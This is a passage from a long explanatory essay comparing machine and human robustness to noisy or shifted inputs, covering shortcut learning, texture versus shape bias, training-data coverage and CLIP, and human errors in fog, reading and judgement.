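If shortcuts explain the losses, training on one kind of noise should give little protection against others, because the network only has to learn a cue that survives that noise. Networks should also make different mistakes from people, because they rely on different cues. The 2018 experiments fit both predictions but aren't independent tests of them, since several of the same researchers wrote the theory afterwards, when they already knew the results.

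A later experiment contradicts the first prediction, at least in its strong form. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, added random static to half of the pictures in each training batch and tuned its strength. This alone matched the best earlier results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, which consists mostly of blur, weather and digital damage rather than static. Results improved further, including on damage other than noise, when a second network learned to generate the most harmful static it could.

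Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 study used far stronger noise. They also started from a network already trained on clean photographs, whereas the 2018 networks learned from scratch. One guess is that mild static weakens many fragile cues at once, while heavy static pushes the network to specialize in that static. Whatever the explanation, the measured transfer shows that training on one kind of noise can help with other kinds.

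### Does a preference for shape protect a network?

Repainting the training photographs had made networks prefer shape and become more robust, but that doesn't establish that the shape preference caused the robustness. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects by training networks on edge maps, which are line drawings extracted from photographs. Edge maps keep the shape and discard the texture.

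On 400 pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, an ordinarily trained network went by shape 63 times, one trained with repainted photographs 144 times, and one trained with edge maps 155 times. If a preference for shape protected networks, the edge-map network should have been the most robust, but its robustness did not improve consistently. Blending repainted edge maps with the original photographs gave the best results, even though it restored the texture and sharply reduced the preference for shape. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles protects the network and that the preference for shape is a by-product. Their experiments used a small network and only 20 categories, but the results make it hard to accept the original explanation unchanged.

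Another of their results fits the shortcut view better. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and used distorted pictures to adjust only the settings that rescale its internal signals. This alone made the network considerably more robust. It had apparently already learned the sturdier cues but gave them too little weight, much as the zebra example would suggest.

### Whether the fragile cue was texture

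More recent work disputes the claim about texture itself. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) partly criticises the design of the pictures with conflicting cues. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so there was more of it to detect. Participants also answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the first criticism with the finding that masking the background texture raised networks' shape scores even though the shapes had not changed.

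Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time. They smoothed away fine detail to suppress texture. To suppress local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, they cut pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces.

| Share of original accuracy kept | Texture suppressed | Local shape suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |

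They read this as a reliance on local shape rather than texture. The comparison between the columns is weaker than it looks, because by their own measures the smoothing left about half of the texture and the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The comparison between the rows is more reliable, because people and networks saw the same pictures. The network with basic training depended far more than people did on small details staying in place, and a better training method removed most of that difference without changing the network's design.

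Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to how the test is scored. A network that recognizes 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same shape preference as one that recognizes 80 and 20 per cent, although the second is much better at both. People also found many of the original textures hard to identify. On new pictures with clearer cues, and with a score that counts all of a network's possible answers, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old test. The new test comes closer to measuring what a network can recognize when a cue is clear than which cue it follows when two conflict, so the two numbers don't strictly contradict each other. Still, "networks see texture and people see shape" is no longer a safe summary, though the broader claim remains that networks can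 depend on local detail that people manage without.

### Different mistakes

The second prediction has held up better. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, examined lopsided errors in the 2018 data, such as calling dogs bottles more often than calling bottles dogs. People's errors were lopsided in 71 per cent of the possible pairs of categories, by an average of about 4 percentage points, compared with 54 per cent and 14 points for the networks. The number of judgements affects the share of lopsided pairs, so the size of the imbalance is the more dependable measure. Human errors were spread thinly over many pairs, while the networks' errors were concentrated in a few categories, which varied with the distortion.

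Training on noise made the networks less biased but no more like people. The average imbalance fell to 3 points or less, slightly below the human figure, while the share of lopsided pairs stayed between 50 and 58 per cent. Caglar and colleagues also found the concentrated pattern in 15 newer systems, though this does not show how current systems compare with people overall.

Unusual errors are weaker evidence for shortcuts than they may seem, because a network that had never trained on static would probably also make mistakes on it that people wouldn't, whichever cues it used. The errors show that a network handles a picture differently from a person, but not which cue is responsible.

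### A shortcut relative to which test?

The main objection to this view is that whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the conditions. Suppose the zebra camera moves to a drone that looks straight down. Body shape might then help the network very little, while the stripes would still be plain, so shape would be the shortcut and texture the reliable cue. Because every rule fails under some change of conditions, people can call any rule a shortcut once it fails, and the label then doesn't explain the failure. Texture may even be the right cue to use. When Burgert and colleagues tested networks that classify land from aerial and satellite pictures, suppressing texture made them much less accurate, which is unsurprising when the task is to tell fields from housing.

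Geirhos and colleagues concede in their paper on shortcuts that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", so they set three conditions for a good test. It should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined right answer, and be difficult for most current models. The second condition excludes asking a network to classify pure static.

The requirement that a test have a right answer answers much of this objection. If people can still see a zebra in a noisy picture, a network that labels it a horse is wrong, whatever one calls the cue that misled it. The requirement that models struggle is harder to defend as part of this reply. It is a sensible way to direct research, but tests selected because models fail them can't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

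A better answer to the charge of circularity is to name the cue first, change only that cue, and predict which pictures the network will get wrong. The stars and moons example passes this test, because moving the shapes was enough to reduce the network to guessing. Changing only one cue is much harder in photographs, and most of the argument over texture has been about this difficulty. A developer can avoid part of the problem by specifying the conditions of use in advance. If a camera will work in fog, the developer can call a cue fragile if fog removes it, without deciding which cues the network should have used.

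## The view that the training data did not cover the case

A classifier trained only on sunny photographs has had no examples of zebras in fog to learn from. On this view, gaps like this cause most of the accuracy loss that AI systems show on poor or unfamiliar inputs, and the systems regain that accuracy as their training sets include more conditions.

The 2018 experiments, in which networks trained on heavy static outperformed people on it, support part of this view. Narrow training data may also explain why networks rely on fragile cues. In the zebra and horse example, training favoured texture because every training photograph was clear. If a tenth of the photographs had contained static, a rule using only texture would have scored 93.2 per cent, and a rule that switched from texture to shape when there was static would have scored 97.2 per cent, so training would have favoured the second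 rule.

### A limit on error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier with two possible answers can do when conditions change:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + D + λ

D is a distance between the two kinds of data. Take any two rules that the classifier could have learned, and measure how often they disagree on the old data and how often on the new. D is the largest gap between those two figures for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the error on old data plus the error on new data of the one rule that makes this total smallest. It is large when no single rule can fit both. (When researchers estimate D from samples, the theorem adds a margin that shrinks as the samples grow.)

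Suppose a classifier can learn only the texture rule or the shape rule from the earlier example. The two rules disagree on 11.6 per cent of clear pictures. Under static, the texture rule always gives "horse" and the shape rule gives "zebra" half the time, so they disagree on 50 per cent, and D, the difference, is 38.4 points. The shape rule has the lower combined error, with 10 per cent in each condition, so λ, the sum, is 20 points.

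| | Texture rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clear pictures | 2% | 10% |
| Highest error under static that the bound allows | 60.4% | 68.4% |
| Actual error under static | 50% | 10% |

The bound holds for both rules, but it gives the sturdier one the worse guarantee.

Developers can estimate D without knowing the right answers for any of the inputs, by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the best such classifier mislabels a fraction e of an equal mix of old and new inputs, D is 1 − 2e. A program can tell foggy photographs from clear ones almost perfectly, so D is near 1, or 100 percentage points, and the bound then allows any error rate. The bound is more useful for showing what extra data can change than for predicting a score.

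More clear photographs can lower only the first term. Labelled foggy photographs can also narrow the gap between the error that training minimizes and the error in fog. If training gives them a weight α and gives the clear ones the rest, that gap is at most (1 − α)(D + λ), so giving fog half the weight halves this limit. More data cannot lower λ, which stays high if the same input has different right answers in the two settings, as with the reclassified giraffes, or if no rule can identify the animal through the fog. A more flexible network can lower λ because it can learn to switch between cues, but a wider choice of rules can also raise D.

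### ImageNet collected a second time

Training and test data can differ even when researchers try hard to make them match. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new version of the ImageNet test set. They took photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, kept to a similar range of upload dates, and hired workers on the same online platform to check the labels under the original instructions. On the 10,000 new photographs, the models tested lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The best model fell from 83 to 72 per cent, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

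Chance could account for only about one point. A more worrying possibility was that a decade of developers had tuned their models to the original test photographs. In that case the newest models, which came out of the most tuning, should have lost the most. They tended to lose slightly less, and the ranking of models hardly changed. The new scores closely followed a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

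with both accuracies in per cent. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest ones from their pool of candidates, the original scores returned almost exactly.

A simple version of the coverage view does not easily explain this result, because no one has identified a condition, such as fog or darkness, that the new photographs contained and the training photographs lacked.

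### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same regularity well beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, from decades-old methods to modern networks, and measured each one's accuracy on familiar data and after a shift. They converted both accuracies into standard deviations by applying the inverse of Φ, then plotted one against the other. A straight line explained 99 per cent of the variation between models when the shift was fog on CIFAR-10 pictures, and 98 per cent when it was satellite images from later years.

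Signal detection theory suggests why the models lie on one line. They would do so if a shift halved every model's d′, the strength of its signal relative to the noise. A model that scored 98 per cent would then fall to 85, and one that scored 84 would fall to 69. Miller and colleagues proved a version of this for simple classifiers and normally distributed data, provided the shift is unrelated to anything the classifier learned. Extra training data with information about the shift breaks that condition and can lift a model above the line. This is close to a mathematical statement of the coverage view.

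Miller and colleagues trained models on between 1 and 80 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Adding more pictures of the same kind raised accuracy both before and after the shift, but accuracy after the shift rose only as much as the line predicted from accuracy before it.

Under some shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar data. When random static was added to CIFAR-10 pictures, models' accuracy on the original pictures explained only 44 per cent of the variation in their accuracy on the altered ones. Models that had detected tumours with 95 per cent accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50 per cent, the level of guessing, to 95 per cent on tissue samples from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship,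 so that models that score better on familiar data do worse after the shift.

### Measuring height above the line

If better models do better everywhere, a high score on shifted data may reflect general skill. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtract the score that the line predicts:

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy the line predicts

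They illustrate the problem with two imaginary models, whose scores appear below with predictions from the ImageNet line of Recht and colleagues.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original photographs | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy on new photographs | 75% | 76% |
| Accuracy the line predicts | 68.6% | 79.7% |
| Effective robustness | +6.4 points | −3.7 points |

Model B labels more of the new photographs correctly, so it is the better choice for someone who only needs to label those. Model A is more worth studying because it has effective robustness, meaning it does better on the new photographs than expected from its accuracy on the original ones, and ordinary progress doesn't bring that. Researchers should be careful about using effective robustness as a target, since a model can raise it by getting worse on the original photographs.

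Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Eighty-six of the models used some technique meant to increase robustness, but most of these techniques gave little or no benefit on natural shifts such as the re-collected ImageNet photographs. Resistance to artificial damage, including blur and static, correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on those photographs.

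Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. On the re-collected photographs, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5 at best, and another model trained on 300 million images still scored slightly below the trend line. People do about equally well on the two sets of photographs. In 2020, the coverage view therefore had better results than any other approach, but they left most of the gap between models and people.

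### CLIP and the source of its robustness

That changed in 2021 with CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from 400 million pictures and their captions from the web. Training adjusts CLIP so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, a program compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a zebra" and picks the closest, so the model needs no training on any particular test's labelled photographs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on seven natural shifts by up to 75 per cent. Its accuracy fell by about 6 points on the re-collected photographs, compared with 12 for most earlier models.

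CLIP differed from those models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of data, the kind of data, the use of captions in training, the use of phrases to classify pictures, and the training objective of matching pictures with captions. Earlier work had ruled out the amount of data by showing that training on random subsets leaves effective robustness unchanged.

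To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with their captions and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. The two models were roughly equally robust, and both were far less robust than CLIP. The researchers then used 15 million varied Flickr images, on which CLIP-style training does produce robustness. A model that learned from the images alone, and used captions only to look up category names, was about as robust as one that learned from images and text together. Changing the phrases that described the categories helped no more than mixing in random guesses would have, and training objectives similar to CLIP's gave little or no robustness when the training photographs came from ImageNet.

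That left the kind of data. The argument is partly by elimination and doesn't identify which property of the web images matters, but the Flickr experiment is direct evidence that changing the images changes the robustness. Language models show a similar pattern. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 saved versions of models and found that the training text largely determined how performance on general text translated into performance on specific tasks, while model size and design mattered much less. The tasks were standard question sets without added errors, so the result supports the coverage view of noisy text only indirectly.

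Later narrow training can undo some of the benefit of broad data. When CLIP's developers fitted a final layer to ImageNet's labelled photographs, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Broad data may also help with some kinds of change and not others. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP was less robust than ordinary ImageNet models in the study's tests, especially to artificial changes and deliberate attacks. It also reports overlap between CLIP's training data and the natural test sets, which could explain part of CLIP's success on them.

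### Had CLIP already seen the test conditions?

If CLIP's web training data already contains sketches, a test on sketches doesn't show that CLIP can handle an unfamiliar kind of picture. Small versions of CLIP take only days to train on one machine, so researchers can remove material from the training set, train again and see what the model loses. One group has done this in two ways.

The first study, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023), removed training images that closely resembled the test images. The researchers combined about 200 million web images with ImageNet's training photographs, and tested on black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's categories. About 3.1 per cent of these sketches had near duplicates in the full web collection from which the web images came, compared with 0.04 per cent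 in ImageNet. For each sketch, the researchers found the most similar ImageNet photograph and deleted every web image that resembled the sketch more than that photograph did. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

After the close matches were removed from the training data, CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. That was still roughly 30 points higher than the 14 per cent or so expected of an ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. The close matches had contributed to CLIP's robustness, but most of it came from something else in the data.

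In the second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed whole styles from the training data. They labelled thousands of web images by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from what they call renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on pictures they had sorted in the same way.

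| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The middle row is the best comparison because its training set differs from the first only in its renditions, while the random sample also contains many images that the classifier couldn't place in either group. The loss stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs alone seems unlikely to remove it.

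The two results are compatible because the studies removed different images from the training data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the first study deleted similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of bicycles and teapots. The second study's classifier found about 11 million renditions still in one of the first study's reduced training sets. CLIP therefore needed training examples in the same style as the test picture, but not close matches to it.

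This supports the coverage view of CLIP's success, since removing the coverage removed most of the advantage. It also counts against the stronger claim that enough variety of any sort produces a model that can handle any new condition. The second study did find some carry-over, as models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, which matters when examples of a condition are scarce.

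### Rare conditions never run out

The main objection is that no training set can include everything. Suppose 50,000 unusual conditions each occur in one photograph in a million. Together they affect about 5 per cent of all photographs, but a random collection of a million photographs would contain no examples of about 18,000 of the conditions. A collection ten times larger would miss only two or three, but it would have only about ten examples of each condition, and would still miss most conditions that occur once in a billion photographs. Conditions can also occur together. Ten independent problems, such as fog, glare and a dirty lens, can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that even if models handled every shift in their tests, other shifts would remain.

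Models trained on very broad data still have gaps. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that modern language models remain vulnerable to many shifts they meet in use, such as very long texts and conversations with many turns. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested six CLIP-type models from different training collections on sketches. Each model produced a short list of likely labels for every sketch. Overall, the lists contained the right label about 85 per cent of the time, but for the worst category they never did, whichever collection the model had trained on. Missing examples may not be the whole reason, because some categories are harder than others even without a shift. The same paper found a milder version of the problem on ordinary photographs of cars.

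Defenders of the coverage view can reply that a training set needn't include every condition if learning carries over from one to another. In the experiments by Rusak and colleagues, training on static also helped with other kinds of damage. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues measured the carry-over directly in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) by training CLIP models on chosen mixtures of styles. A model trained almost entirely on photographs recognized 19.5 per cent of sketches. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1 per cent. A model also trained on sketches of the tested categories reached 44.3 per cent, so the other styles closed a little over two-fifths of the gap.

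Misleading cues can follow the same pattern. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), training two vision-language models on more kinds of misleading cue made them more accurate on kinds they hadn't trained on. It also made them less accurate on ordinary images, perhaps because the cues they had stopped using often help there.

Carry-over from one condition to another isn't reliable enough to settle the argument. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some categories to the training mixture and tested the model on sketches of others, accuracy fell from 30.1 to 28.1 per cent. They suspected that the model had learned a new shortcut, assigning every sketch to one of the categories it had been trained on in sketch form. Using sketches only of categories outside the test raised accuracy to 36.9 per cent, which fits that explanation. No mixture of other styles helped much with very crude doodles.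 Kempf and colleagues found that the model processed doodles with largely separate internal mechanisms, so what it had learned from paintings and clip art was of little use. It is hard to know in advance whether a new condition will behave like the sketches or like the doodles, and a developer with enough pictures to find out could also train on them.

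## The view that people fail in the same conditions

Missing information, fragile cues and narrow training could each explain why a machine fails on a foggy photograph, but a person might fail on it too. On the fourth view, people also lose much of the accuracy that AI systems lose in bad conditions, and machine errors look peculiar mainly because researchers test people under easier conditions. The comparison is with real people, who often perform worse than an ideal observer in experiments on driving, reading and judgement.

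### Driving speed in fog

Fog makes drivers misjudge their own speed, though studies have disagreed about the direction of the error. *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops* (Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle, 1998) suggested that drivers think they are going far more slowly than they are, and so speed up. The Independent's *Fog fools drivers into going faster* (1998) describes the study's two tests. In one, people judged a simulated road to be moving more slowly in misty and foggy scenes than in clear ones. In the other, they had to hold set speeds along a winding road, and they drove faster as the fog thickened.

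Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012) found the reverse in *Foggy perception slows us down*. The earlier simulations had reduced the contrast of everything on the screen equally, which *Motion Perception*, a commentary on the 2012 study, likens to looking through a fogged-up windscreen. Real fog hides distant things more than near ones, so Pretto and colleagues compared a uniform haze with a fog that thickened with distance. They produced this fog with the same kind of formula as Fauzan and Surya used for their fogged photographs. In the severe fog, a patch of road 2 metres away kept 55 per cent of its contrast and a patch 10 metres away kept 5 per cent. The matching haze left 48 per cent at every distance, so the two scenes had the same overall contrast.

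Twelve experienced drivers watched pairs of scenes, each lasting 0.7 seconds, and picked the faster one. Ten others tried to drive at speeds they had practised in clear conditions. The figures below are averages over target speeds of 40, 60 and 90 km/h.

| | Clear | Severe fog | Severe uniform haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed the scene seemed to move at | 65 km/h | 94 km/h | 42 km/h |
| Speed people drove at | 85 km/h | 71 km/h | 101 km/h |

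The difference is probably because near road moves through a driver's view much faster than distant road. At 60 km/h, a patch of road 3 metres ahead of a driver whose eyes are 1.2 metres above the ground moves down the view at about 110 degrees a second, while a patch 30 metres ahead moves at little more than 1 degree a second. Fog hides the slow part and leaves the fast part visible at the edge of vision. To test this explanation, Pretto and colleagues invented an "anti-fog" that hid the near road and left the distance clear. Ten more drivers judged scenes moving at 60 km/h, which seemed to move at 74 km/h in fog and 19 km/h in anti-fog.

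Both results therefore seem right for the conditions that produced them. *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm*, which sums up the later research, reports that results from several experimental methods agree that the direction of the error depends on which part of the view loses contrast. It adds that drivers in fog also tend to overestimate distances, which may be why they follow other cars too closely.

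Pretto and colleagues suggest that drivers should probably heed the urge to slow down in fog, but the drivers in their simulator slowed only a little. In severe fog, with 10 metres of visibility, they still averaged 71 km/h, fast enough to cover that distance in half a second. They were also going faster than the target speeds, which averaged 63 km/h. They were trying to match those targets on an empty road rather than to drive safely, so the experiment can't show what speed they would have chosen for themselves.

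### Reading scrambled words

A popular internet message, written in scrambled words, claimed that the order of letters in a word hardly matters as long as the first and last stay in place. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much the order does matter. The blog post *jumbled letters* gives the reading speeds they found, which can be used to calculate the time needed to read a long passage.

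| Letters shuffled | Words per minute | Time to read 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 255 | 3 min 55 s |
| In the middle of words | 227 | 4 min 24 s |
| At the end | 189 | 5 min 17 s |
| At the beginning | 163 | 6 min 8 s |

Shuffling the middle letters of words slowed readers by 11 per cent, and shuffling the first letters slowed them by 36 per cent. A researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge notes that readers are often unaware of the misspellings.

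The readers still did well on comprehension questions, and later studies of adults reading English also found slower reading with good understanding. The shuffling mostly slowed people down, so a test that counted only right answers would have shown almost no effect. Shuffling is also fairly mild damage, because all the right letters are still there.

### Different verdicts on the same case

People can be unreliable even when nothing is wrong with the input. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe judgement noise, which is unwanted variation in the judgements that different people, or the same person at different times, make about the same case. Unlike noise in a photograph, it comes from the people judging rather than from the input.

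In one of their audits, several underwriters at an insurance company, whose job is to set the price of a policy, independently priced the same realistic cases. The auditors then compared the underwriters in pairs, dividing the gap between their two prices by the average of the two. For example, prices of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by $7,200, which is 55 per cent of their $13,100 average. The median difference was also 55 per cent, while executives had expected closer to 10 per cent.

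Some of this scatter is level noise, which appears when one underwriter charges more than colleagues for everything. Some is pattern noise, as when an underwriter is unusually wary of restaurants but relaxed about warehouses. A third part, occasion noise, is the difference between one person's verdicts on different days. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that scatter deserves as much attention as bias, because of a standard result in statistics:

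average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose prices are $1,000 too high on average and vary around that average with a standard deviation of $3,000. The average squared error is 1 million from the bias plus 9 million from the variation, so removing the bias would eliminate only a tenth of it.

An audit of this kind measures disagreement but doesn't establish the right premium. A program that always returned the same price for the same file would have no judgement noise even if every price were wrong. Some of the disagreement may also come from the case descriptions. If a short description supports two reasonable prices, as the sentence about the parachute supported two readings, underwriters who disagree aren't necessarily making mistakes.

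### Irrelevant facts and irrelevant numbers

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the dilution effect in 1981. People made confident predictions about a student's grades when they knew only how many hours a week he studied, and more cautious ones when they also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants he kept.

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the experiment with 160 undergraduates. They described a student, Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and told participants to predict the average grade, 3.0, if they had no useful information. Some participants also read that Robert was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for more than two months. Beforehand, at least 80 per cent of a separate group had considered each of these facts worthless for predicting grades.

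When participants saw only the study hours, their predictions differed from the average by 0.58 of a grade point. Adding the irrelevant facts reduced the difference to 0.32. Among participants who expected to explain their reasoning in an interview, it fell from 0.62 to 0.11. Their written notes suggest that having to justify themselves made them work harder to find meaning in the irrelevant facts. One decided that Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, and another that his cheerfulness showed he was superficial.

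The dilution effect now looks much less secure. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) gave the grade prediction task to 796 people in a preregistered study and found no dilution (*Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*). Tetlock and Boettger's basic comparison involved only 40 people, so the newer result deserves more weight for grades.

Researchers have also questioned what the effect means where it does occur. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found that it depends on whether the extra facts make the person seem a less typical member of the group. Facts that fit the stereotype of a lazy student can strengthen a prediction of poor grades. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to people assuming, as they do in ordinary conversation, that they are told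 things because they matter. Tetlock and Boettger had warned participants that the information might not be useful, which weakens this explanation for their study, but participants may still have assumed it was relevant. Robert was also invented and had no real grades, so the experiment shows that irrelevant facts changed people's predictions, but not that they made the predictions worse.

Word problems have right answers, so they avoid that difficulty. *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems* (Muth, 1984) found that 200 sixth-grade pupils were less accurate when a problem contained information they didn't need. In a more extreme test around 1980, a mathematics teaching institute in Grenoble told 97 young schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them used the numbers to calculate an age. Both groups were children, who are a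 poor substitute for the adults people usually compare AI systems with. The captain result is also hard to interpret, because many of the children may have known that the animals had nothing to do with the captain's age but assumed that a teacher's question must have an answer.

### What a test allows an observer to show

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that comparisons between people and machines often overlook the difference between competence, which is what an observer knows or is able to do, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. Babies' clumsiness, for example, can hide what they know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats. A fair test can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't pronounce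 English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or fitting the task to each, whichever suits the comparison. For example, an image classifier can label a pattern of grey bars a "crossword puzzle" with high confidence. This seems absurd to a person who is free to answer "grey bars", but the classifier has to choose from its list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same sort of list, the participants agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.

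In another case, an apparent difference between people and networks depended on which patches of photographs researchers tested. People could name an object from a small patch until it shrank past a critical size, and then they suddenly failed. Networks got worse gradually, so the researchers concluded that people recognize objects in a distinctive way. But they had chosen the patches to suit people, and networks failed just as suddenly on patches that suited networks.

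Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that critics judge machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Someone who expects an AI system to ignore every irrelevant detail, for example, may be holding it to a standard that most human readers don't meet.

Researchers could keep adjusting a test until any machine failure disappears, but Firestone argues that some failures would remain. In 2018, researchers trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. The shapes were easy to see, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so none of the usual excuses applied. The finding concerns an older type of network and is weak evidence about today's models, but it shows that Firestone's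 rules don't excuse every machine failure.

### A glimpse of an altered cat

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested machines and people under some of each other's limits. They altered photographs to mislead ten networks, for instance into labelling a cat as a dog. Each network first blurred the picture towards its edges, as the human eye does, so alterations that relied on detail the eye can't pick up would not work. The changes were visible, shifting brightness by up to 32 of 256 steps, but small enough that someone with time to look would generally still see a cat.

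Thirty-eight people then saw the pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by flashes of random black and white that interrupted the brain's processing. For each picture, they had to choose between two animals or two vegetables. In the sessions with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the altered photographs than on the originals.

To test whether this happened simply because the alterations made the photographs messier, Elsayed and colleagues also added the same alterations upside down, which kept the amount of mess but no longer lined it up with the picture. Of the 35 people, 22 did worse with the alterations the right way up. In a further test, neither available answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the answer the alteration favoured more often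 than expected by chance.

The experiment is good evidence that people and networks use some of the same visual cues, but weaker evidence that they fail in the same way in bad weather, because the alterations were deliberate attacks rather than accidental damage.

### Taking a second look

An AI system that matches the accuracy of people who see an image for only a fifteenth of a second may not match them outside the laboratory, where they can usually look longer, walk closer, ask someone or slow down. In signal detection theory, four independent looks offset a doubling of the noise, so a person who can take four looks may do well in conditions where a single glimpse isn't enough.

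Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why extra time protected people from their altered pictures. The brain has many connections from later stages of processing back to earlier ones, and these may correct a wrong first impression. Alternatively, people with extra time may be just as easy to fool, but by different alterations, which nobody can find by studying networks that lack such connections.

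Limiting people to a brief look doesn't always remove their advantage. In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, people saw each picture only briefly but still easily beat the networks on images with blur or static. Easier test conditions for people are therefore not a good explanation of the gap for those networks and those kinds of damage.

Firestone's distinction also matters less to someone deciding whether to use a machine. He asks whether machines process what they see as people do, which he separates from the engineering problem of building them. A passenger in a driverless car needs it to brake, and isn't helped by a competence that the car's cameras or software prevent it from using.

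But people don't always have extra time, or use it well. A driver who has already entered thick fog at 70 km/h has half a second to react. Tetlock and Boettger's participants thought harder when they had to justify themselves, but irrelevant facts influenced them more, though that result now needs to be replicated. A fair comparison for a given job would allow people as much time and as many chances to ask questions as the job does. The time may be minutes for someone reading an X-ray and much less than a second for someone driving.

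## Do machines still see and hear worse than people in bad conditions?

The best machines now match or beat people at naming objects in many kinds of damaged pictures, and at transcribing one speaker over background noise. People still do better in some other conditions, including echoing rooms and conversations with two people talking at once. The networks that did much worse than people in 2018 had been trained on about a million photographs, and larger training sets account for much of the improvement since then.

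### How people lost their lead

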